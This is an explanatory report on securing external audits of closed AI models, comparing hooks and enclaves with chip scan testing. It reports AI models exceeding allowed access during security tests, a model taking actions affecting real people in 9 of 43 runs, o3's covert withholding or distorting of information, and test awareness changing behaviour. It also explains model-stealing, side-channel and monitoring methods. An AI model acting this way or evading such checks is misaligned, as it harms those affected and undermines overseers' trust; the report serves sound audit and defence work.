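Some of the slowdown looks avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping only the layers with hooks in slow mode and replaying the rest, though nobody had done this for the trial. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for many audits, since it affects the auditor's bill and timetable but not the model's customers. Hooks have an advantage over scan chains here, because a developer can leave vLLM-Lens out of the software that serves the public, while a scan chain's selectors slow a chip slightly for its whole life.

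### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a trial with a model whose weights are secret. The trial was meant to protect the auditor's test questions as well as the weights. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has already seen them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam. An evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send the questions through the developer's servers and rely on contracts and promises that the developer won't keep them.

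#### Approving code that nobody may read

Attestation solves this problem easily if both sides can read all the code. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks that an enclave is running this program and then sends it their balance.

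In an AI evaluation, the developer's code for running the model may reveal secrets about how the model works, and the auditor's code may reveal how the auditor marks the answers. Yet neither side can safely approve a program it has not read, since the program might send that side's data to the other.

Even the most secret model code consists of elementary operations from public libraries, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. The proposed solution relies on this and lets each side black out parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates but can be fairly sure that it isn't sending the questions anywhere.

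This check covers direct transmission, but hidden code could still, in principle, disguise information about the questions in the results. The two sides therefore agree on who will receive the results when they submit their code. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, handles the submissions and runs no code until both sides have approved it. Each side can also supply a mock version of its model or test beforehand, so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the original.

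#### Who saw what

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

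Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies from their own test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they then gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the procedure can be carried out with real secrets on both sides, but not how safe the model is.

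The pilot also gave AVERI only black-box access. AVERI received replies to its prompts, the enclave kept both sides' property confidential, and no one gained access to the model's internals. This is comparable to testing a chip only through its pins. The method might also allow access to internals, since an auditor could submit code that attaches hooks and ask the developer to approve it. Trask and colleagues mention probing and steering among the reasons evaluators want weights, but they did not try either.

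#### Where the pilot fell short of its design

Google's code for running Gemini includes proprietary components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, nobody could inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, which was a large concession because the arrangement is only a promise without the check on hidden code.

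The attestation was also weaker than ideal. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the operating system that ran in the enclave, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so an outsider can't reproduce the same file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore supplied the model, the uninspected code, the cloud and part of the proof that the setup was secure. Enclaves are meant to protect a customer from a cloud company, but they assume that the company has little reason to conspire against the customer. That assumption is more plausible for a neutral host than for a company whose own model is being tested. The pilot did make it much less likely that the prompts would accidentally leak into Google's training data, which is the main worry for a public benchmark. An auditor looking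 for something the developer wanted to hide would need stronger guarantees.

The model was also small by current standards. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and ran on one H100, so calling it "frontier-class" is generous. Trask and colleagues say the next step is clusters of protected GPUs. They put the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the H100 rather than on the pilot.

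They found that the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review. This could be a bigger problem for audits of internals than for benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so one approval covers it. An auditor exploring a model's activations chooses each test after seeing the last result, and under these rules the developer would have to read and approve each new piece of code before it ran. The developer would also learn from the requests what the auditor suspects, unless the auditor blacked out the revealing parts.

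#### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The pilot grew out of a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model that was already five years old, and the institute supplied code that tested it on five public questions about biology. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on an evaluation in which each could refuse any computation. It could not show whether either would trust the system with something valuable. The Gemini pilot was the first to do so.

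### Scan testing and its counterparts

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names double-blindness as the ideal for audit infrastructure and treats secure methods as known to be possible. It finds that the engineering work to design, build and integrate these methods is still lacking, as is agreement on which evaluations need which level of access. The two trials fit this description well. Pour Demain put hooks into an enclave, but the model inside was one that anyone can download. Google used an enclave to run a secret model and gave the auditor no hooks. Nobody appears to have published a trial that combines hooks for the auditor with a secret model.

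The table pairs each part of scan testing with its closest counterpart in published work. For example, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed audit results so that users can check whether the model they are using is one that passed.

| Part of scan testing | Nearest published counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Selectors that link the flip-flops | Hooks, as in vLLM-Lens | The library covers only the residual stream, and hooks force a slower mode |
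| A standard test port | The interface in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* | A working version, and agreement among developers to use it |
| Shifting the state out | Activation capture with egress controls | Evidence of how much a thief could learn from what leaves |
| Shifting a pattern in | Steering | A known correct response to the altered state |
| A known order of flip-flops, each with a known function | None | A map of what each activation means |
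| Expected results from simulation | None | A specification of how an honest model's activations should look |
| A list of modelled faults | Collections of models with planted faults | Any assurance that natural faults resemble the planted ones |
| Comparison on the chip, with only a verdict released | A probe that runs in the enclave and releases a score | A probe that auditors can trust without seeing its readings |
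| Disabling test mode before sale | Attestation that the serving software contains no hooks | A lasting barrier, since the developer can load different software later |
| Testing the same chip that the customer buys | The registry in *Attestable Audits* | Adoption by the developers of frontier models |

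## Whether the interface can be kept secure and switched off

No one has published a trial of audit hooks on a secret model, so there is no published record of attacks on such an interface. Anyone judging its security has to reason from related cases, mainly leaks through ordinary customer interfaces, attacks on enclaves, and developers' mistakes in managing outsiders' access.

### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

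The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, set up a taskforce to work out what could go wrong when outsiders test closed models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the results, which draw on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Participants included people from frontier developers and evaluators. Google supported the project, but the report does not necessarily represent Google's views.

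The framework has seven categories of risk, plus weaponisation as a possible outcome. A matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each one. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm easier but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues count six types of access in their summary, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates training data from evaluation results. The table below gives the ratings for three of the eight.

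| Risk | What happens | Queries only | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
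| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an authorised person's means of logging in | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period, and someone exploits it | Medium | Not applicable | High |
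| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access to internals the most dangerous type, because an intruder could use it to tamper directly with the model's behaviour.

The matrix's rows are too broad to rate an audit interface accurately. "Reading internals" covers copying both activations and weights, and its high rating for theft seems to rest mostly on the weights, which the published interfaces would keep from the auditor. An interface that gives out only activations might deserve a lower rating, but the matrix has no row for it. "Writing" also covers both steering a single run and permanently changing the weights.

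The ratings are also expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. All seven categories concern harm to the model or misuse of it, and none covers a developer who spies on the auditor's tests or restricts the interface to hide something.

One of their examples did begin with access for outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's side, as the enclave designs do.

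### Forgotten accounts and stolen credentials

Of these risks, access persistence is the most like a test port that a factory forgot to close. If an auditor finishes work in March but nobody cancels the account, an intruder who breaks into the auditor's computers in June can use the interface as if the audit were still going on. The matrix marks this risk as not applicable to reading internals, which is hard to understand, since an intruder could use a forgotten account to copy activations as easily as to change them.

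Credentials can be stolen while an audit is still under way. The system recognises an authorised person by a password, key or token, so a thief who has one of these can pass as that person. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that intruders had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large amounts of data. The intruders did not need to break into each company, because the companies had already given the chatbot access.

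Something similar has reportedly happened to a frontier developer. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the model's limited release began.

An auditor's account could be a more valuable target than a contractor's because it might give access to the model's internals, and the model may have fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that evaluators who test hacking abilities, and some early customers, get models with reduced safeguards. Otherwise, filters that block dangerous requests would hide what the model can do.

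The remedies for both risks are standard in computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys, permissions limited to what the task requires, and a checklist for ending each engagement. They assign the technical measures to the developer, and the contracts and most of the procedures to both sides jointly.

### Over a megabyte per token

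Activations also make theft harder to notice, because there are so many of them. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, the residual stream for one token takes up

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes. The token itself takes up a few bytes.

Suppose a thief has broken into a server that holds the 140 gigabytes of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, and tries to send them out disguised as the server's normal output. A single conversation at 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, so sending the weights would take about 22 years. If the server normally sends an auditor full activations at the same pace, it produces about 65 megabytes a second, and sending the weights would take about 36 minutes. A busy server handles many conversations at once, which would make the 22 years considerably shorter, but sending a token with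 its activations still takes about 300,000 times as much bandwidth as sending the token alone.

Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. An interface that sent out raw activations would need a very large exception to that rule, though the exception could be small if only probe scores or summaries left the enclave.

### What an ordinary feature gave away

Even small outputs can leak information about a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered parts of several OpenAI models through the same interface that paying customers used. They exploited log-probabilities together with an option to make chosen tokens more or less likely, which customers used for purposes such as keeping answers to a fixed format.

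For under $20, the researchers obtained the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage. This layer is the table of weights that turns the last list of activations into logits. Their copy matched the original except for an unknown mathematical transformation. They also worked out the exact width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not copy the final layers of those two versions, which would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000.

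The final layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's LLaMA 65B, it contains 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for it, but they were worried that anyone could extract exact weights from a commercial model at all.

A companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that the researchers discovered the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the companies in December. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that used the token option and log-probabilities together, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the token option, so its models were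 not vulnerable.

Most providers have since gone further and removed the token option, giving a log-probability only for the token the model produced, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper showed on 32 open models that this still leaks information about a model's architecture. Ellis and colleagues used these single log-probabilities to estimate the models' widths with an average error of 23%, and got four exactly right. By also timing the responses, they estimated the depth and total size of models with at least three billion parameters, with average errors of about 53%.

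However, the attack needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At a dollar per million tokens, it would cost over $200,000 and give only a rough estimate of a number that Carlini and colleagues had found exactly for a few hundred dollars. The restrictions therefore seem to have worked fairly well, although they did not stop the leak completely.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied interfaces that keep the token option but hide all scores and probabilities. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic affects which token comes out, so the tokens alone reveal something about the hidden scores. In a separate experiment that also used only tokens, they extracted the complete final layer of a small model, again up to an unknown transformation. They also found that changing the order of the arithmetic stops one part of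 the leak.

#### Beyond the final layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because the calculations below the final layer are not linear. But they assumed an outsider who sees only the model's output, whereas an auditor who can capture activations sees the numbers that enter and leave each layer.

Gradients could also help someone steal a model. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker with gradients could copy a simple two-layer network almost exactly. They give several reasons why such methods fail on commercial language models, including that customers can submit only tokens, which makes gradients impractical to estimate, and that outputs have limited precision. An audit interface that supplied gradients and activations directly would remove or weaken both obstacles, but others would remain, including the models'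 enormous size and their attention steps. Developers can therefore reasonably treat detailed activations as sensitive, though nobody appears to have shown that an auditor could use them to rebuild a frontier model.

### Watching an enclave from outside

The program inside an enclave still shares hardware with the operator's own software, which can create side channels. These leak information through the effects of a computation, such as its timing or pattern of memory use, instead of through the data itself.

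Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built a tool called TDXRay that records which parts of memory an Intel enclave uses, without decrypting them. They could reconstruct the prompts users had sent to a language model from this record. The leak occurs when the CPU splits the text into tokens, before the GPU starts work, so protecting the GPU does not prevent it. The researchers also used the tool to recover AES keys, a standard test for attacks of this kind. All three Intel server processors they tested were vulnerable. An attacker needs control of the host machine's software but not physical access to the hardware.

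Hornetz and colleagues report that Intel's threat model, the attacks its product is supposed to withstand, explicitly excludes side channels of this type. TDXRay therefore does not break Intel's guarantee. The researchers did not test enclaves from AMD or ARM, though others have shown related attacks on AMD's.

In an audit, the operator may be the developer, and the prompts may be the auditor's secret test questions. An attack like this would then defeat the part of a double-blind evaluation that protects the auditor. The published results concern prompts and encryption keys, not weights, but side channels can also threaten a developer's secrets. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

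This leak looks repairable. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the tokenising step so that it uses memory the same way for any text, and they consider the slowdown acceptable. They suggest that software inside the enclave could also watch for signs of monitoring. In November 2025 they notified Intel and companies that rely on enclaves, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An audit interface would add new software to the enclave, which someone would have to check for similar leaks.

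### Developers who never stop reading

Even a well-protected interface should close when the audit ends. A chip maker can close one permanently by blowing a fuse or moving the chip into another life-cycle state. But the developer of a frontier model has a good reason to keep reading activations after release, because they can help catch people misusing the model.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company already does this for two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, using classifiers that read activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI later said it had added the classifiers to detect the use of its models for cyberattacks.

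Anthropic has published research on probes that reuse the activations of the model they guard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that combining such probes with separate classifiers improves detection. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Anthropic now screens Claude Opus 5's activations across all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

The main attraction of probes is that they need little compute. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. For one token and one layer of 8,192 activations, that takes 8,192 multiplications. A 70-billion-parameter model does roughly 70 billion to process the same token, so the probe adds about a ten-millionth to the computation. Using a separate language model as a monitor could come close to doubling the computation.

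A developer with such a system cannot truthfully say that it has disabled the reading of internals in deployment. It could make the narrower claim that nobody can choose what to read, change the activations or export them. A production probe computes a score from activations with one fixed calculation, so it does not need a general-purpose hook or a way to export 1.3 megabytes per token. Chips that test themselves in service are similar, because their scan chains keep working with no outsider connected.

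Write access should be the easiest part to remove. The classifiers that OpenAI describes read activations and stop the output, neither of which requires steering. The developer could therefore leave steering out of the software that serves customers, which would remove the type of access that Hurel and colleagues rate as most dangerous. But whoever runs the servers could load software that includes steering at any time.

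### Settings left in the wrong state

A blown fuse is permanent, but a software setting needs continued attention, and developers have recently had trouble with such settings.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. That mistake lasted eleven months, and a hook could presumably be left on by mistake for as long.

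In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as the evaluation required.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and that its security work had overlooked outside evaluations in particular. It now asks its evaluators to verify the configuration before every test, to have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and to keep access keys outside the test environment. It is also building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

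These failures show that an organisation can intend a setting to be off and wrongly believe that it is, although none of them involved theft or an interface to model internals. A developer that promises to disable audit hooks after an audit would need some way to check the servers themselves, as well as recording the intended setting.

### Separate copies, time limits and logs

A developer might reply that no fuse is needed, because it can run a separate copy of the model for the auditor, on machines that serve no customers, and shut that copy down on an agreed date. The public servers would never contain the auditor's hooks, so nothing would need to be switched off there.

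This is a strong reply to concerns about outside thieves. A chip needs a permanent barrier because it spends years in the hands of strangers, who can take it apart in a laboratory. A proprietary model stays on its developer's servers, so a thief has to break in over a network or recruit an insider. If someone finds a flaw in the interface, the developer can replace the software the same day. The developer can also start another copy with hooks if investigators need one after an incident, which a blown fuse would prevent.

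How reassuring this is depends on the developer's general security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about the third level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not nation-states with greater resources.

If the separate copy runs in an enclave, shutting it down also destroys the key that encrypted its memory. For that copy, this is almost as permanent as blowing a fuse on a chip. But while the copy exists, it is another set of weights to guard, perhaps with reduced safeguards.

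Time limits directly address access persistence and shorten the time a stolen credential is useful. They do little to prevent fast theft, because at the rate calculated above, someone could send out the weights more than 280 times during a one-week audit. An expiry date therefore needs to be combined with a strict limit on how much data can leave.

Logs help a developer find out what happened, but often too late to stop it. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended, though it monitored some high-risk tests in real time. It now wants evaluators to monitor every run continuously and stop any that goes beyond its agreed scope. The detailed logs that best protect the weights may also reveal the auditor's test to the developer.

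Together, a separate copy, a time limit and a volume limit could protect the weights about as well as the developer already does. They give customers less assurance, because customers' conversations leave traces in the activations that the developer monitors. The developer runs the servers, sets the expiry dates and keeps the logs, so customers have to trust its account of them. Attestation could show that a server was running software with no export route when a customer checked, but the customer would have to check again whenever the software changed.

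## Whether the audited model is the model people use

Customers can rely on an audit only if the auditor examined the model they will use. The developer may serve a different model, by mistake or on purpose, or it may serve the same model, which then behaves differently because the test is over. Hardware engineers have faced both problems, and even checking whether a chip is the one that was tested is difficult.

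### Comparing a finished chip with its design

Anyone who downloads a program can compute its hash and compare it with the published one, but nobody can hash a chip. Even when a chip's design is public, its buyer has to trust the firms that lay out the circuit, make the masks and manufacture the wafers. Azriel and Mendelson, in *Towards Open Scan for the Open-source Hardware*, point out that a dishonest firm could save money by weakening the defences against side channels, without planting anything malicious. The chip would still do everything the customer expects, but it would protect its keys less well.

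Their proposal, Open Scan, dates from 2023 and uses the factory's scan chain for inspection. The maker of an open-source chip would publish instructions for entering test mode, the order of the flip-flops in the chain, the part of the source code that each flip-flop corresponds to, and the factory's own test patterns. A certification laboratory could then take a finished chip, load a state r, give the clock one tick and read out the next state, F(r). The published design predicts a next state F_ref(r). The chip matches the design if both start in the same state and

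F(r) = F_ref(r) for every r

A chip with 10,000 flip-flops has far too many states for a laboratory to try them all, so Azriel and Mendelson substitute four more practical checks:

1. The flip-flops on the chain correspond one to one with those in the source code.
2. Each flip-flop depends on the same others as in the design. To find out, the laboratory flips one bit of a state and looks for changes in the next state.
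3. The chip has no flip-flops outside the chain.
4. The chip and a simulation of the design respond identically to a large set of test patterns. Patterns that would expose every stuck wire in both circuits are very likely to expose other differences between them too.

Some dependencies matter too rarely for the second check to find them. Azriel and Mendelson measure this with a quantity called influence:

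Inf_i(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

where f computes one bit of the next state from a random state x. If f is the AND of two bits, flipping one of them changes the result only when the other is 1, so the influence is 1/2. For an AND of 20 bits, it is 1 in 524,288. The search takes about twice as long each time the influence halves, and the experiments assumed that a laboratory would miss anything below 1 in 30,000. A malicious circuit that waits for one rare combination of bits could therefore pass this check.

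Testers search for hidden flip-flops by letting the chip run for several ticks. In the earlier chain of four, Q4 captures the AND of Q1 and Q2. Suppose the chip also has a fifth flip-flop, outside the chain, that stores whether Q1 and Q2 were both 1 at the previous tick and, if so, reverses the gate's output. A tester who loads 1100 and gives one tick reads 1101, which is correct, and the other two patterns from the earlier table also give correct readings. But a tester who loads 1100 and gives two ticks reads 1100. In the design, 1101 leads to 1101 again, so something outside the chain must have interfered. This search has limits too, since a hidden 32-bit counter could count 4.3 billion ticks before it affects the output.

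Azriel and Mendelson tried the method only in simulation. They used a public collection of circuits with planted malicious additions, called Trojans, and four open-source designs in which they added or removed gates at random. The checks caught all the random changes and all but two types of Trojan. One type had too little influence for the design's own test patterns to expose it, though honest patterns for the altered chip would have. The other changed only the timing of signals, which the simulation ignored.

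A dishonest maker could also produce two versions of a chip and send only the good one to the laboratory. To prevent this, Azriel and Mendelson propose testing randomly chosen chips from those delivered, or every chip where security is critical. After the laboratory has finished with a chip, the maker can permanently close the chip's scan access.

An AI developer could use the same trick more easily, by showing the auditor one model and serving users another. Weights are a file, so comparing two copies is much easier than comparing two chips. But users of a proprietary model never have the file, so they need some way to learn the hash of the model running on someone else's computer.

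### A signed trail from the audit to the user

*Attestable Audits* sets out such a method using enclaves and attestation. It has three steps:

1. Preparation. If the model is too large for the audit enclave, another enclave compresses it and signs a statement that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. A developer with a small enough model can skip this step.
2. Audit. The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
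3. Use. The enclave that serves customers fetches this entry from the log, hashes the model that the developer has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ. Each reply then comes with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

A user's software can check the signatures against the log without seeing the weights or the test questions. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from the model can also show a regulator that the answer came from a model with a passing score, which is evidence that the audit missed something.

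The log makes it hard for the developer to swap models unnoticed, but only if the developer runs both the audit and the public service in enclaves. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker. The paper suggests running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each user can choose which signature to trust. This reduces the risk of a false result but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the weights.

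The preparation step creates a subtler gap, because it allows the developer to have the compressed model audited while serving the full one to users. The signature proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and in the prototype they behaved somewhat differently. The compressed model, which stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full model. It gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, against 2.6%. Other settings also differed between the two runs, including the length of text the model could take in, so compression may not explain all of the difference.

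The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts for each of three tests. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors without GPUs, which made it slow and expensive:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
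| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At the enclave's speed, a reply of 300 tokens takes nearly three minutes. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and GPU enclaves have since reduced the overhead for ordinary conversation to a few per cent. Cost is therefore no longer a strong argument against a registry. Persuading developers to run their public service inside an enclave is probably harder.

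### Looking for a swap from the outside

Even without a registry or the provider's cooperation, customers can compare a service's replies with those they expect from the model they are paying for. This is like Azriel and Mendelson's random testing of delivered chips.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states the problem formally. A provider advertises a model that would give reply y to prompt x with probability P_spec(y|x), but the service gives that reply with probability P_actual(y|x). The tester asks whether the two probabilities are equal for the prompts that matter. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another company, or a further-trained version of the advertised one. A useful test has to detect these substitutions without accusing honest providers.

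*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each reply from a service with others that the tester generates from a separate copy of the advertised model. If the service runs that model, its reply is equally likely to take any place when the whole group is ranked, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. The test can detect changes as small as compressing Gemma's weights to 4 bits. The paper also warns against specially written test questions, because a dishonest provider could recognise them and send only those to the genuine model. Testers should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

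A provider can also swap in a different model for only some replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this using only the returned text. It scores each reply by how unlikely the advertised model would be to produce it. A single unlikely reply doesn't prove substitution, because the advertised model sometimes produces them too, but a second model's replies should be overrepresented among the most unlikely replies in a large batch.

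Honest providers affect these scores too. They may, for instance, use a different temperature T, a setting that divides every logit before the usual formula turns it into a probability:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, so every reply tends to look more surprising. A default system prompt, the instructions a provider puts before every conversation, can also shift the scores. Because these choices affect the whole batch, *API-TAIL* first estimates one temperature that accounts for the shift, then checks whether too many surprising replies remain.

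The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services running models from Qwen and Gemma. When a different model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings. These results are impressive for a test that sees only text, but a single alarm is weak evidence for an accusation. If 50 providers in 1,000 cheated in this way, a test with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false alarm rate would catch about 35 of them and flag about 66 honest providers, so roughly two alarms in three would be false. Repeating the test would help if the errors were independent.

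For frontier models, the greater obstacle is that these tests compare the service's replies with reference replies, and the public has no copy of the weights to generate them. An auditor could in principle collect reference replies during the audit, while attestation shows which model is producing them, and later compare them with replies bought through an ordinary account. But the replies might differ even if the model is the same, because the public service runs other software around it.

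### The same weights in a different system

A matching hash shows that two systems contain the same weights. Much else can still vary:

| What can differ | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The same question gets a different answer under different standing instructions |
| Filters | A classifier stops replies that the auditor would have seen, or the reverse |
| Tools | A model that can browse or run programs can do things that a chat model can only describe |
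| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights or the calculations more coarsely changes some answers |
| Later updates | New instructions, filters or tools arrive after the audit, with no change to the weights |
| Instrumented execution | Hooks force a slower mode, where sums may run in another order and round differently |

If a developer retrains the model, its hash changes, which shows that the old audit no longer applies. Changes to the surrounding system are easier to miss, because an attestation covers them only if someone has included them in what the enclave measures and compares.

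Auditors often want some of these differences. The British AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability on a version without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A result obtained without those safeguards is better evidence of what the model can do than of what a customer could get it to do.

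The same evaluation shows why tools matter. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left it connected to the internet, as it usually did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The same weights could not have done this without the connection. An audit report would therefore need to list the tools and safeguards in use, along with the model's hash, for readers to tell which findings apply to the public service.

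### Circuits and models that recognise a test

Even an exact copy of the deployed system may behave differently in an audit if it can detect that it is being tested. Azriel and Mendelson consider the chip version of this problem probably the most serious limitation of Open Scan. The selectors in front of a chip's flip-flops need a signal that indicates test mode, and a malicious circuit can read that signal and stay inactive until the test ends. In an extreme case, a chip could bypass its own logic and play back stored answers. Extra test patterns would soon expose that, but a small Trojan could hide completely. None of the circuits in their experiments were designed to hide from testing, so the good detection rate does not apply to circuits that are.

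The proposed remedy is to observe the chip in normal mode as well as during tests. A small added circuit would hash the flip-flops' contents, and the laboratory would compare the result with the hash that the design predicts. The comparison would show whether the chip behaves differently outside a test, without revealing the contents.

An AI model has no wire that carries such a signal. Hooks that only copy activations leave the text and the calculation unchanged, apart from rounding, so the model has no way to detect them. The prompt is usually what gives a test away, for example by offering an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Nobody needs to plant the behaviour, either. Apollo Research attributes it to a general ability to reason about circumstances, which models acquire in training because it helps them with their tasks.

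Apollo Research's definition of evaluation awareness includes both noticing a test and adapting to it. It helps to separate the two, because a model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway would cause an auditor no trouble. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. It is fairly easy to count how often a model notices a test, but finding out whether noticing changes its behaviour takes an experiment.

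#### Editing what o3 wrote to itself

Apollo Research and OpenAI ran such an experiment on OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it acts. They measured how often the model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, and then edited its reasoning to see whether that changed the rate.

| Edit to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
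| Remove passages about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert passages about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the idea of a test nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, and inserting it cut the rate by about a quarter. The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because the two experiments started from different rates. Both results suggest that thinking about a test makes covert actions less likely. They are stronger evidence than a correlation, which could arise if a model mentioned tests more often in situations where it would behave well anyway.

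The experiment required permission to rewrite the model's reasoning and let it continue, which ordinary black-box access does not include, but it did not require activations. It also worked only on awareness that o3 had put into words.

#### Awareness that stays unspoken

Apollo Research reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness in 6.5% of its turns and spoken awareness in 0.8%, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic itself reports a total of 7.6%, which also includes turns with both kinds. Another 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify.

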